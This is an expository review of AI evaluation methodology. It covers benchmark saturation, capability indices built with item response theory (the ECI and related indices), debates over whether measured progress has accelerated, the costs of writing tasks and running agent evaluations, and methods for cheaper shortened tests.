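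*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text benchmarks, most of which developers often report or researchers often cite. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems attainable in practice. If the top models' scores are bunched well below that level, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might spread the scores out again. The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, since models can outscore people and still differ measurably from one another.

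To put a number on saturation, they compare the best score s₁ with the fifth-best score s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference),

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

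These counts depend heavily on how the study calculates the noise. Benchmark sizes ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions. The study's formula treats the benchmark as if it had 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 4 points for the gap and an index of 0.78, or high saturation. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. The study sorts benchmarks into five saturation classes, and only 18% stayed in the same class when Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions. The order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92),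 so the study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of what share are saturated.

The index also measures only the first half of the definition. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models bunched at 30% produce much the same result as five bunched at 95%.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the benchmarks' properties together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though that trend alone was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. This is partly because more questions mean less noise in the formula, but a larger test really can detect smaller gaps.

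Several popular safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or other closed answers, and benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Benchmarks covering several languages seemed to resist saturation better, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help either, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a substantial benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, but they are expensive to make because expert time is the main cost of writing hard tasks.

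If leading models all pass nearly all of a benchmark that tests some ability well, they may simply have mastered that ability, so saturation isn't always a fault. But it makes progress hard to track over time. A model from 2021 scores near zero on a benchmark that is hard enough for current models, and current models score near 100% on benchmarks from 2021, so no single benchmark can show how far apart the older and newer models are.

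### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by fitting an item response model to benchmarks instead of individual tasks. Each benchmark counts as one large item, and the model predicts scores by

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of the combinations were missing. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own standardised runs and the rest from outside sources, where the harness often differed from one model to the next.

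Models tested on different benchmarks are linked through models tested on both. Suppose model A was tested only on an old benchmark, model C only on a new one, and model B on both, and that both benchmarks have a slope of 1. On the old benchmark, A scores 50% and B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the new benchmark, B scores 27% and C scores 73%, which puts C two units above B and therefore four units above A. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the fit needs many overlapping models. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

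The method costs very little, because it reuses existing scores and the fit takes a few seconds. But an error in one link affects every comparison that depends on it. If a faulty harness had halved B's score on the new benchmark, the method would have placed C too far above A.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The effect of that 1.05-unit gap on scores depends on the benchmark's slope. If GPT-4 scores 50% on a benchmark, the formula predicts that GPT-5 will score 74% if the slope is 1 and 96% if it is 3.

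The numbers are hard to interpret on their own, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing them with those of familiar models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, was above GPT-4 by about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also compared capability with time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, accounting for 85% of the variance. Individual benchmarks with enough data predicted it less well, with a median R² of 0.62. By the fitted formula, one unit of capability corresponds to a roughly 40-fold increase in time horizon.

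Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for capability is a simplification. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The S-shaped curve is also only approximate at its ends. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25%, not 0%, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model had yet scored well on them.

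### The published indices and their error bars

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to regularly updated data and rescales the results to more convenient numbers. It defines its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no error bars in Epoch AI's published scores for models up to December 2025. One unit in the Rosetta Stone study equals about 24 ECI points.

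| Model | Release | ECI | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 96.2 to 117.4 |

The intervals of the three newest models overlap, so the index gives only weak grounds for ranking them. The overlap does not prove that the models are equal, because an error in a shared benchmark shifts several models' scores together and partly cancels out of the differences between them, as in the paired comparisons of the previous section. Epoch AI has since changed its method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the new version, which has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between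 models.

In the table, the strongest models have the narrowest intervals, even though benchmarks lose precision at the top. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found the same pattern on a separate scale built from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The median standard error fell from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth, the opposite of what Zhu had expected. The main reason is that developers and leaderboards test the newest models on more benchmarks. Combining benchmarks on a common scale therefore does reduce the ceiling problem, as long as somebody keeps paying for harder benchmarks and for running the models on them.

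Two related indices are harder for outsiders to examine. The first is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, plotted it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The second is METR's own index, the MCI, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) fits to METR's tests of public models. The three indices have separate scales, so a ten-point gain on one may not equal a ten-point gain on another.

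### Rankings can be right when distances are wrong

An ordinal scale puts things in order. An interval scale also makes the distances between them comparable, as on the Celsius scale, where the step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°. An ordinal scale is enough for choosing the better of two models, but saying that progress has sped up, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, requires an interval scale.

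Zhu's study tested whether distances hold up on a scale of this kind. Its purpose was to measure how fast the price of AI falls when quality stays constant. New models tend to cost about as much as the models they surpass, so list prices barely move while buyers get more for their money. To capture this, Zhu estimated how much more expensive a model is for each unit of capability. Each month's change in the price index is then

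change in average log price − (price per unit of capability × change in average capability).

Multiplying by a change in capability only makes sense if the distances on the scale are right.

Ten benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, link the older and newer parts of the scale. Each anchor needed at least ten scores on each side of July 2024 and still had to separate recent models. Zhu was able to test nine of the anchors for whether models of equal estimated capability scored differently depending on their year of release, and found that they did on six. This pattern could have arisen because newer models had seen the questions in training, but newer models also differ from older ones in other ways. The anchors also had weaker data than the other benchmarks, because developers had reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves, compared with 19% of the scores on the other benchmarks.

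Zhu refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors. The ranking of models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales, but the price index changed a lot. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the annual fall in quality-adjusted prices shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 log points, or from about 59% to 32%. With a standard correction for measurement error, it shrank from 0.75 to 0.35 log points.

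The average gain in capability over the period was almost the same on both scales. However, changing the scale halved the estimated price of a unit of capability because it changed the distances between the models. Zhu cannot establish which set of distances is more accurate.

However, under the method that Zhu specified before the analysis, the fall shrank only from 0.51 to 0.34 log points, and the 95% interval for the difference (−0.32 to 0.67) includes zero. That method is known to understate the link between price and capability, which makes it less sensitive to a change in the scale. But it is the only one of the three that Zhu chose in advance, so the evidence that the distances shifted is weaker than the two larger figures suggest. Even so, a near-perfect rank correlation does not guarantee correct distances, because stretching one part of a scale and squeezing another leaves the rank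 correlation at exactly 1.

### Whether capability has an interval scale at all

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful distances. For indices like the ECI, he traces the problem to the S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic formula puts scores of 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% one unit apart, but nothing in the data requires those steps to be equal. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well and imply different distances.

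The formula also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching. Lewis argues that without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. More scores would narrow the published intervals but would not determine the distances between models, because those distances come from the choice of curve.

Test theorists have a well-known way around this problem. If every task has the same discrimination, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on every task, so distances on the scale have a definite meaning. Benchmarks would have to be built or selected very carefully to meet this condition. Lewis objects that even then, the unit would measure success on those tasks, which may not rise in step with the capability people care about. A school mathematics test could measure the odds of answering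 its questions on a perfect interval scale without showing that one pupil is "twice as good" at mathematics as another.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Lewis grants that using a different reasonable curve would change the details of the ECI's history but leave its broad outline much the same. Users who want to predict how a model will do on a benchmark it has not been tested on can also judge the index by how accurate its predictions are, whatever its units mean. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' fit explained 81% of the variance on average.

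The correlation with time horizons gives some further support, since human working time has real units. But a scale in human time also has uneven steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted an item response model to 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model also uses a logistic curve to estimate difficulty, so their result is not a fully independent check on distances either.

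### What this means for claims of acceleration

Suppose a published index y is some smooth, increasing function of true capability, y = f(θ). Its rate of growth is f′(θ) × dθ/dt, and differentiating again gives its acceleration:

d²y/dt² = f′(θ) × d²θ/dt² + f″(θ) × (dθ/dt)².

Even if capability grows at a steady rate, an index of it will accelerate wherever the function that converts capability into the index curves upwards. A claim that progress is "exponential" or "linear" is therefore largely a claim about the scale. Time horizons, for instance, have grown roughly exponentially, so their logarithms have grown roughly linearly.

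A sudden break in the trend is sturdier. At the moment of the break, capability has a single value, so f′(θ) is the same just before and just after it. If capability starts growing twice as fast overnight, so will any index that depends smoothly on it. (Researchers have to estimate growth over months or years on each side of the break, so a curved scale can still distort the factor somewhat.)

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, about when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year. The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and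 no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But it notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably.

Lewis suggests instead that the 2024 break reflects a change in the scale itself. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models were strongest. In the ECI fit, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The fit is meant to allow for different slopes, but it does so correctly only if every benchmark follows the same kind of curve and tests the same general ability. If the mix of abilities tested shifted towards reasoning just as reasoning models arrived, part of the apparent acceleration came from the change in the tests. METR's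 scale may change in a similar way between its shorter and longer tasks, so Lewis does not count the time-horizon result as independent confirmation.

He calls his case far from conclusive, and the evidence so far fits both explanations. Measuring the trend using only benchmarks in use both before and after 2024 would be an obvious test, but many of those benchmarks are now saturated, which was the reason for joining benchmarks.

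The choice of models also affects the trend. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the ECI trend by company and argued that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company sped up once, at a different time, and the overall frontier did not speed up twice. nostalgebraist notes that the data after the second speedup are sparse and noisy.

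There is a similar question about the AECI. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's AECI graph with different trend lines and subsets of models. The points fitted quite well to a one-time jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay's version also includes a change of slope, so they disagree about how much of the gain to attribute to the jump and how much to the faster growth.

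### A measure without tasks

Developers can also compare models by their pretraining loss, which avoids the problem of changing benchmarks. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches the model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Developers often express this loss as perplexity. They can calculate it for every model on the same unseen text, without a grader or a pass mark.

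OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, using text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Epoch AI and nostalgebraist describe earlier breaks in the ECI, where the rate of improvement increased by closer to a factor of two.

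If perplexity and the ECI both depended smoothly on one underlying capability, their trends would break at the same time and by the same factor. They don't, which suggests that the two measures respond to different things. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Improvements in that stage can raise benchmark scores, and therefore the ECI, without changing the loss. Improvements in pretraining lower the loss directly but raise benchmark scores only to the extent that they help with the benchmarks' tasks.

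The size of the break may also be partly due to a slow period before it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the earlier trend was unusually flat, and comparing against it exaggerates the change in the underlying pace of research. gw presents this as the default explanation rather than an established fact. Kaplan has now published Anthropic's loss curve as well, so researchers can compare a second company's history, but the loss values are comparable only if both companies measured loss on the same text.

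## What it costs to write tasks and run evaluations

To divide a budget between tasks and runs, an evaluator needs to know how much it costs to write a new task and to run a model on it once. Both costs are far higher for long agent tasks than for exam questions. A difficult exam question may cost a few hundred dollars to write and about a dollar to run, while a realistic programming task can take an engineer more than a week to write and cost tens of dollars to run.

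### What expert-written tasks cost

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of academic knowledge, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. According to Epoch AI, the exam had nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI development, offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The prizes came to $500,000, or $200 per question in the final set.

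That figure understates the labour, because almost four fifths of the questions won no money. Their writers could become co-authors of the paper instead. One contributor reports on a personal page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* that 14 accepted questions earned $500 in total, or about $36 each. Developers who couldn't offer co-authorship of a prominent paper would probably have to pay much more.

A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, estimated that FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, cost $400,000 to $2 million in total. The commenter started from the $300 to $1,000 per problem offered in Epoch AI's job adverts, added salaries and overheads, and assumed about 1,000 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the current number as 338, so the true total may have been lower, though the fixed costs would have been spread over fewer problems.

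Checking and correcting tasks after they are written adds further expense. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so checking a problem by solving it takes about as long. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Tasks for agents take even longer to write. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) gives a hypothetical budget for a programming benchmark of 1,000 tasks. Each task takes 60 hours of work by a software engineer who costs $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, so one task costs $15,000 and the whole benchmark costs $15 million. A third of the tasks become too easy each year, and replacing them costs another $5 million. Heiner works for Surge, which sells this kind of expert labour and so benefits from large budgets. With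 engineers at $100 an hour and 20 hours per task, the benchmark would cost $2 million. At $250 an hour, the average prize for a question in Humanity's Last Exam would have paid for 48 minutes of work.

Using unsolved problems avoids part of the expense of writing tasks, since nobody has to work out the answers in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of open research problems, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. Mathematicians still have to find suitable problems, write the checkers and confirm any solution that passes. The problems are also so hard that only the most capable models could solve any of them, so they can't be used to compare models that solve none.

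### Why the price of new tasks may keep rising

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out an economic model in which good benchmarks become steadily more expensive and companies pay for too few of them. In the model, a system's score is

score = quality + bias + noise / B,

where B is what they call the benchmark's validity, which here means how well its tasks separate the leading systems. If the noise has a variance of σ², it adds σ²/B² to the variance of the score. Validity is a weighted sum over the tasks:

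B = sum of weight × φ(difficulty − frontier capability) × (1 − exposure).

The function φ is highest when a task's difficulty equals the capability of the best models, and it falls as the task gets easier or harder than that. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable a task has become, for instance because it has appeared in training data.

As models improve, the easy tasks drop out of the sum, and the remaining signal comes from tasks that used to be among the hardest. Esposito and Zhang assume the shape of φ, but item response theory gives the same pattern and benchmark data support it, so this is the best-supported part of their model. The noise term is more arbitrary. In their model, with fixed weights, doubling the number of equally good tasks doubles B and cuts the noise variance to a quarter, but doubling the number of independent tasks actually only halves the variance.

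Esposito and Zhang let C(θ) be the lowest cost of producing a task of difficulty θ, and assume that C rises with θ at an increasing rate. A useful new task must have a difficulty close to the frontier, so replacing a worn-out task becomes more expensive as the frontier moves up. They assume an increasing rate because few people combine deep expertise with the skill of designing tests that current models fail, and they argue that ten thousand ordinary annotators cannot replace a hundred such people.

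Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium people earned over their main job was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the assumption that harder tasks cost more per hour. The data compare kinds of work rather than years, so they don't show how the cost changes as models improve, and they cover more than writing benchmark tasks. The 28-point difference is also small compared with the effect of task length, since a 60-hour task costs 60 times as much as a one-hour task at the same wage. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, and the company gains if buyers believe that expert judgement is scarce.

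Ranking tasks by difficulty is enough to check whether harder tasks cost more, but checking whether costs rise "ever faster" also requires knowing how much harder one task is than another. Those distances on the difficulty scale are as open to dispute as the distances on the capability scale.

Suppose a benchmark creates a total value V for everyone who relies on it, but its producer receives only a share α of that value. More spending is worthwhile for society until another dollar adds only a dollar to V. The producer stops earlier, when another dollar adds only a dollar to αV. If V grows with the square root of spending, for example, the producer's best level of spending is proportional to α², so a producer who receives half the value spends a quarter of the amount that would be best for society.

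This conclusion follows from the assumption that α is below 1, but Esposito and Zhang do not measure α. The assumption is plausible for a public benchmark, since anyone can quote its results for free. But a producer can raise its share by restricting access. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath problems and owns them, and Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers.

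Good benchmarks could survive rising costs. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* argues that if only one team had an unsaturated benchmark, that benchmark would be extremely valuable, so benefits might keep pace with costs. Another speaker suggests judging benchmark budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue. In the model, this would mean that V rises along with C. Spending would then grow, but the gap between what producers spend and what would be best for everyone would remain.

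### The cost of running question sets

The cost of running evaluations was already a concern before AI agents. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that HELM, a collection of 42 test scenarios that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees for each commercial model. Testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000. Developers may also pay to test one model many times, because they evaluate versions saved throughout training. Pythia, a family of 16 small research models, had 2,464 saved versions, and evaluating them all could cost more than training the models had.

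Reasoning models raised the price again. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, paid $2,767 to run seven benchmarks on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and $109 to run them on GPT-4o, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. o1 produced eight times as many tokens (pieces of text), and each token cost more. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 on a single evaluation of Claude Fable 5 with Humanity's Last Exam, more than for any earlier model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Running Artificial Analysis's full index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

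### The cost of testing agents

An agent may call a model hundreds of times on one task, and each call can include all the text so far. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, covering 9 models and 9 benchmarks. The average was less than $2 per run, but the cost varied widely. For each million tokens, Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output, while Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs from $0.08 to $32 per task on 50 software repair tasks from the same leaderboard, depending on the model and harness.

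Some tests require the agent to train models or reproduce research. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, a total of 1,800 processor-hours. Hugging Face prices these at $2,700, and the fees for OpenAI's o1-preview bring one full evaluation to about $5,500. In PaperBench, an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With o1 as the agent, each paper costs $400 in fees and $66 for an AI grader that follows a detailed marking scheme. Including processor time, all 20 papers cost about $9,500.

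The table gives the range of cost figures Hugging Face collected for one full evaluation, meaning one run on every task. The last column is the highest cost divided by the number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one full evaluation | Highest cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline section | 50 | $0.31 to $180 | $3.60 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $5 to $1,610 | $5.37 |
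| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $7.80 to $2,829 | $17 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $4 to $1,600 | $32 |
| MLE-bench | 75 | about $5,500 | $73 |
| PaperBench | 20 | about $9,500 | $475 |

Later figures are similar. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which one evaluation of the most expensive of three leading models cost more than $2,200 on SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software tasks that involve images. Long office tasks in the benchmark AA-Briefcase cost $17.79 each with Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 with Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models by October 2026, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing because the runs are expensive.

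### What repeated runs add to the bill

Most of these prices cover only one run per task. Hugging Face calculates that running each task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Doing the same for PaperBench would raise the cost of evaluating one agent to more than $75,000.

The extra $280,000 buys more precision for some questions than for others. With the variances from the earlier budget example (0.10 between tasks and 0.06 between runs), eight runs per task reduce the standard error of a single model's score by only 18%, but they halve the standard error of the difference between two models on the same tasks. Directly observing how often an agent succeeds eight times out of eight also requires at least eight runs per task.

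In practice, evaluators repeat cheap tasks and run expensive ones once. In the current version of Artificial Analysis' index, each model gets five attempts at each of 40 hard science problems and 100 tasks based on long documents, but only one at each of the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase. The earlier advice that expensive tasks justify more runs applies less strongly to a leaderboard, which pays to write each task once but pays to run it on every model. If a task costs $15,000 to write and a run costs $20, the budget formula recommends about 21 runs per task for an evaluator testing one model. With 50 models, one more run per task costs $1,000, and the recommended number falls to three.

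### Higher spending does not guarantee higher scores

On Online Mind2Web, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 to run and scored 40%. An agent built on GPT-5 with a different harness cost $171 and scored 42%. With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the two agents did about equally well, though one cost nine times as much. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%, a gap far too large to be noise.

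A leaderboard that shows only scores gives developers no reason to avoid such waste. Kapoor and colleagues therefore plot scores against cost and mark the frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on both. But single runs on small benchmarks often cannot establish where that frontier lies. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined the frontiers for seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks, which included 35 steps from a cheaper agent to a higher-scoring one. For 27 of those steps, the results did not establish statistically that the more expensive agent was better, so a buyer who chose it might pay more for no improvement.

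Evaluators can also pay for runs whose results they can't use. Kapoor and colleagues found a major fault in one harness for τ-bench only after paying for the evaluations that used it, and had to exclude the results.

### Four ways to shorten a test

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin et al., 2026) reviews 119 papers on cheaper evaluation. Nearly all the methods are designed to reproduce the full benchmark's result from fewer runs. If the full benchmark's answer key contains errors, a successful short version will reproduce their effect on the result too.

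**Coarse-to-fine testing** spends most of the budget on the models that could still win. Flash-HELM tests every model on a small sample, then tests only the top candidates further. Its developers found that HELM kept nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computation. A related method, successive halving, drops the weaker half of the agents after each round. Suppose 16 agents each attempt 30 tasks. The best eight attempt 60 more, the best four of those another 120, and the last two another 240. That takes 1,920 runs, while testing all 16 on 500 tasks would take 8,000. On the leaderboard's software repair tasks, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* used 6.6% of the full cost to reach its target for selecting an agent. The method identifies a winner with fewer runs but leaves imprecise scores for the other agents, and it eliminates a good agent that does badly by chance on the first 30 tasks.

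**Anchor questions** work because models tend to pass or fail certain questions together. The evaluator takes many earlier models' results on every question, groups questions with similar patterns of success, and picks one anchor from each group. A new model answers only the anchors, and each answer is weighted by the size of its group. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) combined this approach with item response theory to predict how a model would do on the remaining questions. It cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an average error of under 2 percentage points.

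Most of that saving comes from accepting a 2-point error, not from the anchors. For a model that scores 70%, about 330 random questions would give an average error of 2 points, so accepting that error reduces the test from 14,000 questions to 330. The anchors reduce it from 330 to 100, whereas a random sample of 100 would be off by an average of 3.7 points. A 2-point error is small enough to place a model roughly on a leaderboard but too large to separate models with similar scores.

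**Adaptive testing** chooses the questions during the test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a repeated cycle in which the evaluator estimates the model's ability, asks the question that is most informative at that estimate, and updates the estimate. The evaluator therefore doesn't ask a strong model the questions it would almost certainly pass, and can stop once the standard error is small enough.

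In an adaptive test, the evaluator has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. The wait hardly matters for short questions but is a serious drawback for agents. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation times from weeks to hours by running hundreds of tasks in parallel, and an adaptive test loses much of that gain. Ling and colleagues add that different models take different questions, which makes direct comparison harder, and that early stopping needs a statistical rule designed for it. An evaluator who checks after every task and stops as soon as the gap between two models exceeds 1.96 standard errors will report false differences much more than 5% of the time.

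**Mid-difficulty filtering** is simpler and was designed for agents. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and preserved the rankings well. Even in the hardest trial, where the new agents used an unfamiliar harness, the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But the filter needs a benchmark with enough mid-difficulty tasks, and SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, had only four.

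Running fewer tasks saves money, but not always in proportion. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared several ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The full benchmark cost about $225 for a typical agent, so a fifth of it would cost $45 if all tasks cost the same. The actual costs ranged from $41 to $80, because some methods picked tasks that took longer. *EarlyEval* tries to save money within each run instead. It trains a program to predict from an agent's first steps whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction passes a confidence threshold.

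### Why agent tests shrink less

Hugging Face reports savings of 100 to 200 times for question sets and 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks, but no general method for tests that involve training models. Much of the difference arises because question sets had far more questions than a rough ranking requires. A 140-fold cut leaves MMLU with 100 questions, but would leave less than one task in a 50-task benchmark. Using anchors on MMLU saves a further factor of about three, which is similar to the saving from filtering on agent benchmarks.

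Results on one agent task also predict results on others less well. In Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between the results on two tasks ranged from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so no single task can replace many others. There are also fewer past results, with 13 to 101 agents per benchmark and usually one noisy run per task. An agent's results depend on its harness as well as its model, so patterns found with old harnesses may not apply to new ones.

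OpenAI, which developed PaperBench, lowered the cost from about $9,500 to $4,200 in a variant that doesn't require running the agent's code to reproduce the results. This variant measures whether an agent can write the code for a paper, which is a narrower ability than replicating the paper.

### When a new model differs from the old ones

Anchors, adaptive tests and filters all depend on new models behaving like old ones. Each anchor question in a 100-question version of MMLU represents about 140 questions because earlier models passed or failed them together. If a new model learned the anchor's topic but not the rest of the group, it gets credit for all 140, and its estimated score is too high by up to a percentage point. A random sample of questions has more random error, but its error bars reflect that error accurately. The other methods can reduce random error but add a bias that can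 be detected only by running the full benchmark.

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods of predicting a new model's full benchmark score from its answers to at most 50 questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. When the old and new models came from the same mix, most methods were more accurate than averaging the new model's scores on a random sample of questions. One of the best and simplest methods was to ask 50 random questions and predict the full score using a regression on earlier models' results. It cut the average error by 37%.

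They then calibrated the methods on weaker models and applied them to the strongest ones, as evaluators must do whenever a better model appears. Most methods no longer beat a plain random sample. The exception was a method that uses the predictions but corrects them:

estimate = average prediction over all questions + average of (result − prediction) over the random sample.

If the predictions are systematically too low for a new model, the second term corrects for this on average. Poor predictions therefore fail to reduce random error but do not introduce a bias. The gains were modest, and they shrank as the new models outperformed the old ones by wider margins.

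Short tests preserve agents' rankings better than they predict their scores. In Ndzomga's trials, the rank correlation between the short and full tests stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, while the share of score variance that the short tests explained fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. Ndzomga recommends short tests for routine rankings and full ones when a benchmark is new, when results may have drifted, and after major jumps in capability. The filter also needs updating, because tasks that half of last year's agents passed may be easy for nearly all of this year's.

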